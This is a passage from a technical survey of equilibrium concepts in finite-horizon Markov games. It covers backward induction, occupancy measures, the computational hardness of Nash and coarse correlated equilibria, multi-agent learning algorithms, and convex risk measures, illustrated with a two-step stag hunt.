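which never falls when one of the later values rises, whether θ is positive or negative. Other ways of allowing for risk do not have this property. Suppose a player scores an uncertain payoff by its mean minus its variance. A fair coin toss between 0 and 1 then scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, while one between 0 and 3 scores 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75. The better prize gets the lower score, so the proof no longer works.

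### Building an equilibrium from the last step

The one-step deviation principle also gives a proof that Markov perfect equilibria exist. We start at the last step, H, where every state is an ordinary matrix game with the rewards as payoffs. By Nash's theorem, each of these games has an equilibrium, so we choose one for each state and record its value to each player. We use these values to calculate the action values at step H − 1, choose an equilibrium of each stage game there, record its values and continue back to step 1. The chosen policy is an equilibrium of every stage game, so no player can gain from a one-step deviation and the policy is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

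Kearns and colleagues turn this argument into an algorithm for two players. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) uses the same proof for any finite number of players. The running time grows with the square of the number of states, apart from the time needed to find an equilibrium in each stage game, which can itself be hard. When a stage game has several equilibria, Kearns and colleagues choose one with a "Nash selection function", which can be any rule that picks one equilibrium from each matrix game. If the rule can also depend on the state and step, every Markov perfect equilibrium comes from some rule, because the players' strategies in each stage game must form an equilibrium of that game.

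In the two-step stag hunt, we begin by selecting one of the three equilibria in Rich. We already know the payoffs at Start for two of them. If both hunters will hunt stag in Rich, then at Start hunting stag together is worth 7.6, hunting it alone is worth 2 and hunting hare is worth 5. If both will hunt hare in Rich, these payoffs are 6.7, 1.5 and 4.5. The mixed equilibrium is worth as much to each hunter as (Hare, Hare), so it also gives 6.7, 1.5 and 4.5.

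Both versions of Start are stag hunts with three equilibria each, so the whole game has nine Markov perfect equilibria if we ignore what happens in Poor. The table shows each equilibrium's total value to a hunter.

| Equilibrium in Rich | Both hunt stag at Start | Both mix at Start | Both hunt hare at Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 7.6 | 5 (Stag with probability 0.54) | 5 |
| Both mix | 6.7 | 4.5 (Stag with probability 0.58) | 4.5 |
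| Both hunt hare | 6.7 | 4.5 (Stag with probability 0.58) | 4.5 |

The choice of a later equilibrium can determine which equilibria exist earlier. Suppose that hunting stag together at Start gives each hunter only 1.7 instead of 4. In a game played once, neither would hunt stag, since Hare gives 3. But if the hunters will hunt stag in Rich, hunting stag together at Start is worth 1.7 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.3, while switching to Hare gives 5, so (Stag, Stag) is an equilibrium at Start. If they will hunt hare in Rich, hunting stag together at Start is worth 4.4 and switching to Hare gives 4.5, so (Stag, Stag) is not an equilibrium there.

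The players also need to expect the same later equilibrium. In the original game, suppose each hunter thinks the other will choose Stag at Start with probability 0.56. If player 1 expects both to hunt stag in Rich, she hunts stag at Start. If player 2 instead expects both to hunt hare in Rich, she hunts hare at Start, and player 1 hunts stag alone.

Kearns and colleagues note that the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of states. Choosing between them matters much less in two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibria of a matrix game have the same value and the players' strategies from different equilibria still form an equilibrium together. In other games, even small calculation errors can change which equilibrium a rule selects. Kearns and colleagues also give an algorithm for very large games that estimates action values by sampling next states instead of going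 through all of them. Its computation per decision does not depend on the number of states, but grows exponentially with the number of steps. Because the samples are random, both players have to follow the same copy of the algorithm.

### One big matrix game

Another way to extend equilibrium to policies is to treat each complete policy as a single action. Players choose their policies simultaneously before the game starts, and the payoffs are the policies' total values. This turns any finite-horizon Markov game into a matrix game, to which Nash's theorem applies directly. Anagnostides and colleagues use this construction, with all history-dependent policies as actions, to define correlated equilibria of Markov games.

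The matrix for the two-step stag hunt is small if we leave out history-dependent policies and the irrelevant choice in Poor. Each policy below lists the action at Start, then the action in Rich, and the entries are player 1's payoffs.

| Player 1 / Player 2 | Stag, Stag | Stag, Hare | Hare, Stag | Hare, Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 7.6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Stag, Hare | 6.7 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
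| Hare, Stag | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Hare, Hare | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In each column, player 1's best response is to use the same policy as player 2. The matrix therefore has four pure equilibria, all on the diagonal. These are the four Markov perfect equilibria in which neither player randomises.

This approach soon becomes impractical. With 10 states, 10 steps and 4 actions, a deterministic Markov policy specifies an action for each of 100 state-step pairs, so each player has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Even an algorithm that scales well with the number of actions could not read a matrix that large. Some methods avoid this by including only a small set of trained policies, but then an equilibrium only guarantees that no player would do better by switching to another policy in the set.

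The big matrix also leaves out what the players would do after an unexpected move. It contains only the total payoffs from the start, so in the example with the home, the policies that would leave player 1 hunting stag alone in Rich are still an equilibrium of the big matrix. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) objects that such equilibria require players to commit to behaviour in stage games they do not visit, and calls this often unrealistic.

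### Why a policy's value is not concave

We can write a Markov policy as a list of action probabilities, one set for each state and step, instead of using a matrix with 10⁶⁰ rows. In the game with 100 combinations of state and step and 4 actions, this takes only 300 independent numbers per player. The possible lists form a convex set, since the average of any two is another valid policy. But a policy's value is usually not a concave function of these numbers.

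A player's expected payoff may not be concave in her own policy, even when she is the only player. Suppose she earns a reward of 1 only if she opens a door at the first step and a chest behind it at the second. If she opens the door with probability x and, once behind it, the chest with probability y, her expected payoff is xy. The policy x = y = 0 is worth 0 and x = y = 1 is worth 1, so concavity would require the policy halfway between them, x = y = 1/2, to be worth at least 1/2, but it is worth only 1/4.

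Many results about matrix games and other convex games rely on concave payoffs. In a zero-sum matrix game, two players who repeatedly make small improvements to their strategies can cycle, but their average strategies still approach an equilibrium. The proof needs convexity, so it does not carry over to average policies in Markov games, as Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) discuss in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*. Zero-sum Markov games still have equilibria, and the players' maximin and minimax values still agree, as Shapley proved.

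The door and chest also show how a player can get stuck. The policy x = y = 0 is the worst possible, yet a small change to x alone or y alone leaves her payoff at 0. She never gets behind the door, so changing what she would do there has no effect on her payoff. A one-step check at the chest would show that opening it is worth 1. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that rarely visited states are the only source of this problem. If the starting distribution gives enough weight to the states that a best response would visit, a policy that no small change can improve is close to a best response. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) uses a related fact to prove that equilibria exist without concavity. It first shows that Nash policies are the fixed points of a rule that moves each player's probabilities in the direction that raises her payoff. To obtain a Markov perfect equilibrium, it gives every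 state some probability of being the starting state and then lets the added probabilities go to zero.

### Randomising once or at every step

In the big matrix game, a player randomises once, by drawing a complete policy before the game starts, whereas a Markov policy randomises separately at every step. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two methods are equivalent when players have perfect recall, meaning that they remember what they did and what they knew at the time. Any way of randomising over complete policies can then be replaced by a way of randomising at each step, and vice versa, without changing the probability of any course of the game, whatever the other players do.

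For example, suppose player 1 privately tosses a coin before the game to decide whether to hunt stag at both steps or hare at both. She can get the same result by tossing the coin at Start and repeating her choice if she reaches Rich. This policy is history-dependent, because her choice in Rich depends on her choice at Start. A Markov policy that chooses Stag with probability 1/2 in both states is not equivalent. If player 2 always hunts stag, player 1's payoff is 6.05 when she tosses once and 5.95 when she tosses at each step, the same as with the shared coin earlier.

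A different Markov policy does match the single coin against this opponent. With the coin, player 1 reaches Rich after hunting stag with probability 0.45 and after hunting hare with probability 0.25, so in Rich she hunts stag with probability 0.45/0.70 ≈ 0.64. If she randomises at Start as before and then independently chooses Stag in Rich with probability 0.64, she again expects 6.05. But if player 2 hunts hare at Start, player 1 is equally likely to reach Rich after either choice, and the matching probability is 0.5. A Markov substitute generally has to change with the opponent, unlike Kuhn's step-by-step policy, which works against every opponent.

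### Occupancy measures

The probabilities 0.45 and 0.25 are part of an occupancy measure. For player i, let dₕ(s, aᵢ) be the probability that the game is in state s at step h and she chooses aᵢ there. If the others' Markov policies are fixed, her total payoff is

Σ dₕ(s, aᵢ) R̄ᵢₕ(s, aᵢ), summed over all steps, states and actions.

This is linear in d. The probabilities must be nonnegative and consistent from one step to the next:

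Σ dₕ₊₁(s′, aᵢ) = Σ dₕ(s, aᵢ) P̄ᵢₕ(s′ | s, aᵢ) for each state s′.

The left side sums over player i's actions and the right side over states and actions. At step 1, all the probability is in the starting state. These conditions are linear too, so player i can find a best response by linear programming, with 400 variables in the ten-step game instead of 4¹⁰⁰ policies. To turn the result back into a policy, she divides dₕ(s, aᵢ) by the total probability of being in s at step h, as *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) sets out. In states she never reaches, the total is 0 and she can choose any action, so we cannot determine from occupancy measures alone whether an equilibrium is Markov perfect.

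In the door and chest example, the value is the probability z of opening both, which can be anything from 0 to x, the probability of opening the door. Averaging the occupancy measures of "open neither" and "open both" gives x = 1/2 and z = 1/2. This policy opens the door half the time, and whenever it opens the door, it also opens the chest, so its value is 1/2. Averaging the action probabilities instead gave a policy with value 1/4.

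The set of best responses can also be convex in occupancy measures but not in policies. Suppose staying at home is worth 3 to player 1 and player 2 would hunt hare in Rich. From the start, player 1 can then best respond either by staying at home while planning to hunt stag in Rich or by going out and hunting hare. If she averages the two policies' action probabilities, she goes out half the time and then hunts stag half the time, which is worth only 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which Fink used to prove that equilibria exist in Markov games with many players, requires the set of best responses to be convex. Requiring a best action in every state solves the problem here, because player 1 must then hunt hare in Rich and can mix freely between staying at home and going out.

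That solution relies on each state having a value. *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2024) studies games with no last step in which a player's payoff can be any continuous, concave function of her occupancy measure, such as one that rewards variety or imitation. These payoffs generally can't be split into separate rewards for each step, so the usual state values and Bellman equations are not available. The paper proves that equilibria still exist, using the fact that the set of best-response policies, though not convex, can be continuously shrunk to a point.

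Occupancy measures make one player's problem linear, but they do not turn the whole game into a convex one. The transition probabilities P̄ᵢₕ in the consistency conditions depend on the other players' policies, so each player's choice changes which occupancy measures are available to the others. In the two-step stag hunt, let the hunters choose Stag at Start with probabilities p and q. The probability of reaching Rich is then

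0.5 + 0.4pq.

For fixed q, this is linear in p. If both probabilities can vary, the product pq causes the same problem as xy did. The hunters reach Rich with probability 0.5 if p = q = 0 and 0.9 if p = q = 1. At the midpoint, p and q would both be 1/2 and the probability of Rich would be 0.7. But two hunters who each choose Stag half the time reach Rich with probability 0.6, so the midpoint is impossible and the set of joint occupancy measures is not convex. This problem would disappear if the hunters' choices had no effect on the probability of Rich.

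Gemp and colleagues' algorithm uses both descriptions. It adjusts the players' action probabilities, which each player can set independently, to reduce an upper bound on how much any player could gain by deviating. The bound is derived from the occupancy measures. The algorithm works well in their experiments but is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Similar methods for simpler games start from the joint policy with the highest entropy, which is easy to find because every player chooses all actions with equal probability. In convex Markov games, even finding that starting point requires searching a non-convex set.

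## Which equilibria can risk-neutral players compute or learn?

Every finite-horizon Markov game has a Markov perfect equilibrium, but the proof requires a Nash equilibrium of every stage game and gives no fast way to find one. How hard it is to reach an equilibrium depends on which kind the players want, what their policies can depend on, and whether they know the game or have to learn it by playing. The table lists the main cases for risk-neutral players. "Efficient" means that the time or data needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the game.

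| Kind of equilibrium | Players know the game | Players learn by playing |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, two-player zero-sum games | Efficient | Efficient |
| Nash, all games | PPAD-hard, even with one step | PPAD-hard |
| CCE, Markov policy that can depend on the step | Efficient | Efficient with shared randomness |
| CCE, history-dependent policy | Efficient | Efficient with shared randomness |
| CCE, mixture of a few product policies | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard, and can take exponentially many episodes |
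| CCE, stationary Markov policy, no last step | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |

### Nash equilibrium is hard from the first step

A Markov game with one state and one step is a matrix game. An algorithm that efficiently found a Nash equilibrium of every finite-horizon Markov game would therefore do the same for every matrix game, so the Markov problem is PPAD-hard too. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls this hardness "by inheritance". The hardness is worst-case, and some games, such as the two-step stag hunt, are still easy.

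Adding states does not seem to make a Nash equilibrium much harder to compute. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* shows that approximating a Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete in discounted games, where play has no last step and later rewards count for less. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game is in the same complexity class.

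Accepting a larger error helps less as the number of players grows. According to Deng and colleagues, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, efficient algorithms for three players find strategies from which no player can gain more than about 0.5 by changing strategy alone. With more players, the guaranteed error approaches 1, which any strategies achieve. Assuming the PPAD-ETH conjecture, Deng and colleagues prove that for every error below 1, there is a fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm achieves it.

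Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is also hard to compute when players are nearly rational. A logit player maximises her expected payoff plus ε times the entropy of her strategy, which lies between 0 and ln A if she has A actions. The expected payoff of her quantal response is therefore at most ε ln A below that of her best action, so every logit QRE is a Nash equilibrium up to an error of ε ln A. If ε shrinks fast enough as the number of actions grows, an algorithm for QRE would solve a PPAD-hard problem, even in games with only one step.

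Two-player zero-sum games avoid these problems. Linear programming finds an equilibrium of a zero-sum matrix game efficiently, and all its equilibria have the same value. At the last step, each state is therefore worth v to player 1 and −v to player 2, whichever equilibrium they choose. Adding these values to the rewards of the previous step gives action values that again sum to zero, so the stage games at all earlier steps are zero-sum too. Finding an equilibrium of the whole game requires solving one linear program for each state at each step, or 100 for a game with 10 states and 10 steps.

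### Solving for a CCE one step at a time

In a general game we can work backwards in the same way if we ask for a CCE of each stage game instead of a Nash equilibrium. The unknowns at state s and step h are the probabilities μ(a) of the joint actions. They must be nonnegative, add up to 1 and satisfy

Σₐ μ(a) [Qᵢₕ(s, a) − Qᵢₕ(s, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0 for every player i and every fixed action a′ᵢ.

These conditions are linear in μ, so finding μ is also a linear program. We solve it for every state at the last step, record the values, use them to calculate the action values one step earlier, and repeat until we reach the first step. The result is a Markov policy that can use different probabilities at each step. Daskalakis and colleagues describe the method as folklore.

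The policy is a CCE of the whole game by the same backward argument that showed we need to check only one-step deviations for Nash equilibrium. Here, a deviating player ignores the mediator and commits to her own policy. The linear program ensures that no fixed action in any stage game beats following the mediator. Remembering the past would not help her, since the mediator draws afresh at every step. If each stage game is solved only to within an error δ, the errors add up to at most Hδ.

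If the hunters toss a new fair coin at each step, Rich is worth 3.5 to each of them and the whole game is worth 5.95. At Start, hunting stag together is then worth 4 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 7.15, hunting it alone is worth 1.75 and hunting hare is worth 4.75. A hunter who commits to Stag at Start gets 4.45, and one who commits to Hare gets 4.75. Both are less than 5.95, so the coin is a CCE of the stage game at Start, as well as of the one in Rich.

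The stage-by-stage conditions are stricter than the definition of a CCE. Suppose the players still use the coin in Rich, but at Start player 2 always hunts hare while player 1 hunts stag with probability 0.05. Player 1's expected payoff is 4.6. She would get 4.75 by always hunting hare at Start and then following the coin in Rich, but the definition of a CCE only compares her payoff with what she would get by ignoring the mediator for the whole game. Without the coin she can get at most 3 in Rich, and so at most 4.5 in total. The policy is therefore a CCE even though player 1 makes an obvious mistake at Start.

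The linear program has one unknown for each joint action, so it is efficient only relative to the size of the reward table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. The players also need a shared random signal at every step, which a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium does not require because it is a product policy.

### Why stationary equilibria are harder

The result changes if the policy cannot depend on the step. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that, in discounted games, it is PPAD-hard to find a CCE that uses the same probabilities whenever the players return to a state. This holds even with two players and a discount factor of 1/2, and even when a fixed positive error is allowed.

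Their games are turn-based, meaning that only one player's action matters in each state. Correlation therefore doesn't help, because there are no simultaneous choices to coordinate. A CCE is effectively a Nash equilibrium in these games, so any hardness result for one applies to the other.

The proof starts from a generalised circuit, a set of variables between 0 and 1 linked by gates. Each gate requires one variable to approximately equal some function of others. Unlike an ordinary circuit, a generalised circuit can contain loops, and finding values that satisfy every gate is PPAD-complete. Daskalakis and colleagues represent each variable by the probability that the player who controls a given state chooses action 1 there. They turn each gate into a few states whose rewards and transitions give some player a reason to deviate if the gate's condition fails.

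A simplified NOT gate could work as follows. In state X, player 1 chooses between a safe payoff (action 0) and moving to state Y (action 1), where player 2 chooses. Player 1 gets a prize in Y if player 2 chooses action 0, and the safe payoff is worth half a prize. Player 1 should therefore choose 0 in X if player 2 usually chooses 1 in Y, and 1 if player 2 usually chooses 0. Suppose another gate requires Y to copy X. If the players choose action 1 with fixed probabilities x in X and y in Y, the only way to satisfy both gates is x = y = 1/2. A large circuit has many such loops, and the players must satisfy all their gates at once.

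The difficulty disappears when the game has a last step, because the players' choices can be worked out backwards from it. The player in charge of the final state picks her best action, the player before her responds to that choice, and so on, with no need to randomise. In the example, if X and Y are both set to 1 at the last step and each gate responds to the choices one step later, then working backwards takes the pair (x, y) from (1, 1) to (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and back to (1, 1). A step-dependent policy allows the choices to keep cycling like this. The games in the hardness proof are therefore easy to solve with a finite horizon and step-dependent policies. In a discounted game, players who accept a small error ε can even stop planning after about ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, that is ten steps.

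Mazumdar and colleagues, in the 2024 version of their paper, correctly cite the theorem for the hardness of stationary CCE and of stationary correlated equilibrium, a stricter concept. The theorem would be the wrong citation for the claim that Nash or quantal response equilibria are hard to compute in finite-horizon Markov games. Those problems are hard because they are already hard in matrix games, and the evidence for that is older work on matrix games. The theorem gives no evidence that a finite number of extra steps adds a new difficulty.

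If the equilibrium has to hold in every state, the theorem's proof needs no further assumption. If it only has to hold on average over starting states, the proof for a fixed error originally relied on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture that generalised circuits stay hard even if a small share of the gates can fail. OpenAI proved this conjecture in September 2026, in a preprint that Deng and colleagues cite, so the proof no longer depends on an unproven conjecture.

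In turn-based games, every CCE is a Nash equilibrium, but *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the hardness does not depend on this. In its discounted games, both players affect the rewards but only one ever affects the next state, and finding a stationary Markov CCE is still PPAD-complete. Finding a CCE becomes easy if the players draw a shared seed once at the beginning and follow whichever stationary policies it selects. The seed links their behaviour in different states, which a stationary Markov policy cannot do.

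### What makes learning difficult

So far, the players have known the rewards and transition probabilities. If they have to learn them by playing the game repeatedly (each play is called an episode in reinforcement learning), two more problems arise.

First, each player's environment changes as the others learn. If player 1 hunts stag at Start and player 2 does so with probability q, player 1 reaches Rich with probability 0.5 + 0.4q. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, this probability falls from 0.86 to 0.54, although the rules of the game are the same. Player 2 may also have changed how she plays in Rich, which would change what Rich is worth to player 1.

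No-regret learning handles changing payoffs in a matrix game, where a player can calculate what each alternative action would have earned her in a past round. In a Markov game, an alternative policy would also have led her to different states, and what would have happened there depends on the other players' policies, which keep changing and which she cannot see. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, call this a central obstruction to extending the matrix-game argument to Markov games.

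The other problem is the number of joint actions. Ten players with four actions each have over a million joint actions in every state. With 10 states and 10 steps, trying each one 100 times in every state at every step takes over 10 billion trials. If each player only needs to try each of her own four actions 100 times, 40,000 trials are enough, because all ten players can experiment at the same time. The number of trials then depends on the size of the largest single action set rather than the number of joint actions.

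### V-learning and its successors

V-learning, which Chi Jin and co-authors introduced in 2021, achieves this saving. Each player keeps a value estimate and a separate no-regret learner for every state and step. When she reaches state s at step h, the learner for that state and step picks her action. She then sees her reward and the next state s′. The learner takes the action's payoff to be this reward plus her estimate for s′ at step h + 1, and she moves her estimate for s at step h slightly towards that total. A bonus for rarely visited states encourages exploration. She doesn't need to know what the other players did, because their actions affect her learning only through her own payoffs.

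*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* confirms that the data V-learning requires grows with the largest action set, but points out that the resulting CCE is not Markov. To play it, the players use a shared random number to draw the same earlier visit to the current state, and act as they did then. In the next state they draw again, but only from visits before the episode they just drew. The hunters' actions in Rich therefore depend on their draw at Start.

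Daskalakis and colleagues obtain a Markov policy with SPoCMAR, an algorithm that learns backwards. It first learns how to play at step H, fixes its estimates of the values there, then collects new data for step H − 1, and so on, so later values stay fixed while the players learn each step. For every state it has reached reasonably often, the algorithm stores a policy that leads there, so it can return to collect more data. It assigns the highest possible value to all other states, which makes the players try to reach them. In the final policy, the players draw from the joint actions recorded at the current state and step, regardless of what happened before.

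Leaving out logarithmic factors, SPoCMAR needs at most on the order of

H¹⁰S³A / ε³

episodes to come within ε of a CCE, where S is the number of states and A is the size of the largest action set. This is polynomial, but hardly practical: with 10 states and 10 steps, H¹⁰S³ alone is 10¹³. The bound is a worst-case guarantee and the algorithm may often need far less. The players also need shared randomness during learning, and the equilibrium holds only from the start of the game.

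More recently, Yorulmaz and Basar gave an algorithm that approaches a CCE at a rate of (log T)/T over T rounds when all players follow it. Standard no-regret learning in matrix games guarantees a rate of 1/√T. For T = 10,000 and ignoring constants, these are about 0.0009 and 0.01. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, considers players who prepare for the worst case within a range of transition probabilities, and proves a bound that depends on the size of the largest action set rather than on the number of joint actions. The algorithm returns a Markov policy that is an approximate CCE from every initial state, but it needs a simulator that can sample the next state after any joint action.

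### Learning without coordination

In matrix games, players who each run their own no-regret rule approach the set of CCE without coordinating. Foster, Golowich and Kakade prove in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that this does not extend to finite-horizon Markov games in general. If PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, then no polynomial-time algorithm gives every player vanishing regret when they all run it independently. This holds even for a small, fixed number of players who know the game. Players who don't know the game may need exponentially many episodes in the number of players, even with unlimited computing power.

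The reason is that a player in a long game can learn from earlier steps of the same episode. T episodes of independent learning produce a mixture of T product policies, and the players draw one of these to follow to the end. A player who watches the others' actions can work out which one they are following. The number of steps this takes grows only with the logarithm of T. From then on, the others' remaining randomness is independent of anything she could be told, just as in a Nash equilibrium. If she still cannot gain by deviating, play in most steps must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game. An efficient way to find such a mixture would therefore also find Nash equilibria.

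The matching game with inferior copies gives an example. Suppose playing A⁻ or B⁻ lowers a player's payoff by 0.4. In a single round, a fair coin that sends both players to A⁻ or both to B⁻ is a CCE worth 0.6 to each, against 0.5 for committing to A. If the game lasts ten rounds and the players use a new coin in each, following the coins earns 6 and the best alternative earns 5, so this is still a CCE. If they use one coin for all ten rounds, a player can choose A in the first round, see whether the other player chose A⁻ or B⁻, and play the matching A or B from then on. She expects 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 instead of 6, so the single coin is not a CCE.

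She needs memory to do this, and a Markov policy that depends only on the round would earn at most 5. So it matters which alternative policies a regret guarantee covers. One line of work achieves vanishing regret for independent learners, but only against Markov policies and, as Yorulmaz and colleagues point out, only in games where players affect each other's rewards but not the transitions.

V-learning and SPoCMAR are consistent with the hardness result. Both produce policies that use new shared randomness at every step, so these policies can combine behaviour from far more than T product policies, and an observer cannot identify one that the players will follow until the end of the episode. V-learning also has no guarantee on the players' regret during learning.

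The result does not rule out slow algorithms. Yorulmaz and colleagues give one in which independent players come within about T^(−3/(3H+1)) of a CCE after T episodes, even when players may deviate to history-dependent policies. In the basic version, after each episode, each player sees the exact expected value of each of her actions in every state. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 requires the following number of episodes.

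| Horizon H | Episodes |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 500 |
| 2 | about 50,000 |
| 5 | about 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | about 5 × 10²⁰ |

The running time is exponential in the horizon. With discounting, it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential, because only a limited number of early steps matter much. Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that, under PPAD-ETH, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a CCE made up of polynomially many product policies to every inverse-polynomial accuracy in discounted games. PPAD-ETH is the assumption that the problem that defines PPAD takes time of roughly 2ⁿ, where n is the length of its description.

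The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be true, takes time 2^(cn) for some c > 0. OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 refuted it, with an exponent smaller than n by a factor of about √(log n)/log log n. This does not directly contradict PPAD-ETH because, as Deng and colleagues explain, the "roughly" in PPAD-ETH already allows for savings of this size.

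Some older lower bounds assume the refuted hypothesis, including one for finding approximate Nash equilibria with a high total payoff. The hypothesis no longer supports them, but Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that their conclusions can still be true. A fast algorithm for that Nash problem would solve SAT in about 2^(√n) time, far faster than the new algorithm. The PPAD-hardness of Nash equilibrium, stationary CCE and independent no-regret learning does not depend on either hypothesis.

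## What does it mean to be risk-averse over several steps?

A risk-neutral hunter is indifferent between a certain payoff of 3 and a gamble that yields 4 with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise. A risk-averse hunter prefers the certain 3. To model her preference, we need a rule that gives every uncertain payoff a single score. We also have to decide which uncertainty the rule covers and, in a game of several steps, whether to apply it once to the total payoff or at each step.

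### Scoring an uncertain payoff

Mazumdar and colleagues use convex risk measures, a class of rules from mathematical finance. There, a risk measure ρ(X) is a number to keep small. Since our players maximise, we use the score C(X) = −ρ(X) instead. The three axioms then read:

- Monotonicity: if X pays at least as much as Y in every outcome, then C(X) ≥ C(Y).
- Translation invariance: a sure extra amount m adds exactly m to the score, so C(X + m) = C(X) + m.
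- Convexity of ρ: C(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ λC(X) + (1 − λ)C(Y) for every λ between 0 and 1.

Under the last axiom, diversification doesn't hurt. Someone who owns half of each of two risky farms gets the average of their harvests every season, and this blend scores at least as well as the average of the two farms' separate scores. Tossing a coin to decide which farm she owns is a different gamble, because she then gets all of one harvest and none of the other.

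The expected payoff satisfies all three axioms. The mean minus the variance fails the first, as the earlier coin-toss example showed.

Föllmer and Schied proved in 2002 that, with finitely many outcomes, the rules satisfying these axioms are exactly those of the form

C(X) = min over distributions p of { E_p[X] + D(p) },

where D is a penalty function. A risk-averse player can therefore reason as if an adversary chose the probabilities to hurt her, but had to pay her D(p) for choosing p. One direction of the theorem is easy to see. Raising X raises every expectation in the braces, adding m adds m to all of them, and a minimum of linear functions of X is concave. In most applications the penalty measures how far p is from the real distribution q, and a parameter τ > 0 scales it:

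C(X) = min over p of { E_p[X] + (1/τ) D(p, q) }.

A larger τ makes it cheaper for the adversary to move away from q, so the player is more cautious.

A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), which gives the entropic risk measure. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to each p(x) equal to a common multiplier, as we did for the logit rule. The result is that p(x) is proportional to q(x) exp(−τx), so the adversary shifts probability towards low payoffs. Substituting this back gives

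C(X) = −(1/τ) ln E_q[exp(−τX)].

This is the certainty equivalent of X, the sure payoff that the player likes as much as the gamble. It approaches the expected payoff as τ goes to zero and the worst possible payoff as τ grows.

Suppose a hunter in Rich believes that her partner will hunt stag with probability q. Hare gives her 3 for certain. Stag is at least as good if q exp(−4τ) + 1 − q ≤ exp(−3τ), so she needs

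q ≥ (1 − exp(−3τ)) / (1 − exp(−4τ)).

| τ | Certainty equivalent of Stag if q = 0.9 | Probability needed for Stag |
|---|---|---|
| towards 0 | 3.60 | 0.750 |
| 0.1 | 3.52 | 0.786 |
| 0.5 | 3.01 | 0.898 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.968 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.998 |

At τ = 1 and q = 0.75, where a risk-neutral hunter is indifferent, Stag is worth only 1.33. The partner hunts stag with probability 0.05 under the adversary's distribution, so the expected payoff is 0.21, and the penalty adds 1.12.

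Another widely used measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average payoff over the worst share α of outcomes. Here the adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α without penalty, but by no more than that. If all payoffs double, CVaR doubles too. The entropic certainty equivalent does not, because doubling the payoffs has the same effect on choices as doubling τ.

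### Whose randomness counts?

A player's payoff in a Markov game can vary because her opponents randomise, because the next state is random, and because she randomises herself. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) calls the risk from opponents' actions "policy risk" and the risk from the next state "environment risk", and lets players treat them differently. The player controls her own randomisation but not these two risks, and if her randomisation is also counted as risk, an equilibrium may not exist.

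*Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) gives a zero-sum game that shows this. In one version, the row player receives the following payoffs and the column player receives their negatives.

| Row / Column | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 0 |
| Down | 0 | 2 |

Row wants to match (Up with Left, Down with Right) and Column wants to avoid a match, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose Column is risk-neutral and Row values a strategy by her average payoff over the worst 60% of outcomes, counting the randomness from her own mixing. If Column plays Left with probability 8/15, Up and Down are each worth 0.22 to Row. Mixing them evenly is worth only 0.17, because it makes a payoff of 0 more likely than Up does and a payoff of 2 less likely than Down does. At every other probability, Row strictly prefers one pure action to the other and to any mixture. Row therefore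 never mixes, and Column's best reply to a pure action is pure, so the game has no equilibrium of any kind.

Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, prove that such failures are common. They call a valuation strictly convex if a mixture of two strategies always scores less than the average of their separate scores, unless both produce the same distribution of payoffs. A player with such a valuation never mixes in equilibrium, provided the game has no coincidences among its payoffs (it is enough that all of the player's payoffs differ). This is because a mixture scores less than the average score of its actions, which is at most the score of the best one. If every player has such a valuation, only pure equilibria can exist, and about 37% of large random games have no equilibrium.

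Allowing a small error doesn't solve the problem, since in some versions of Crawford's game some player can always gain about 10% of the total value by changing strategy. For several valuations, including the mean minus the variance, it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium. Fiat and Papadimitriou regard this as stronger evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness.

With entropic risk, an equilibrium exists even when players count their own mixing. Maximising −(1/τ) ln E[exp(−τX)] is the same as maximising E[−exp(−τX)], so such a player maximises her expected payoff in a game where −exp(−τR) replaces each payoff R. Nash's theorem applies to that game. Mazumdar and colleagues write that leaving out a player's own mixing appears to be necessary for existence, which is right for convex risk measures as a class but not for the entropic measure.

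Leaving it out restores existence for the whole class, at least when the penalty is continuous. The simplest way is to score each pure action separately and average the scores:

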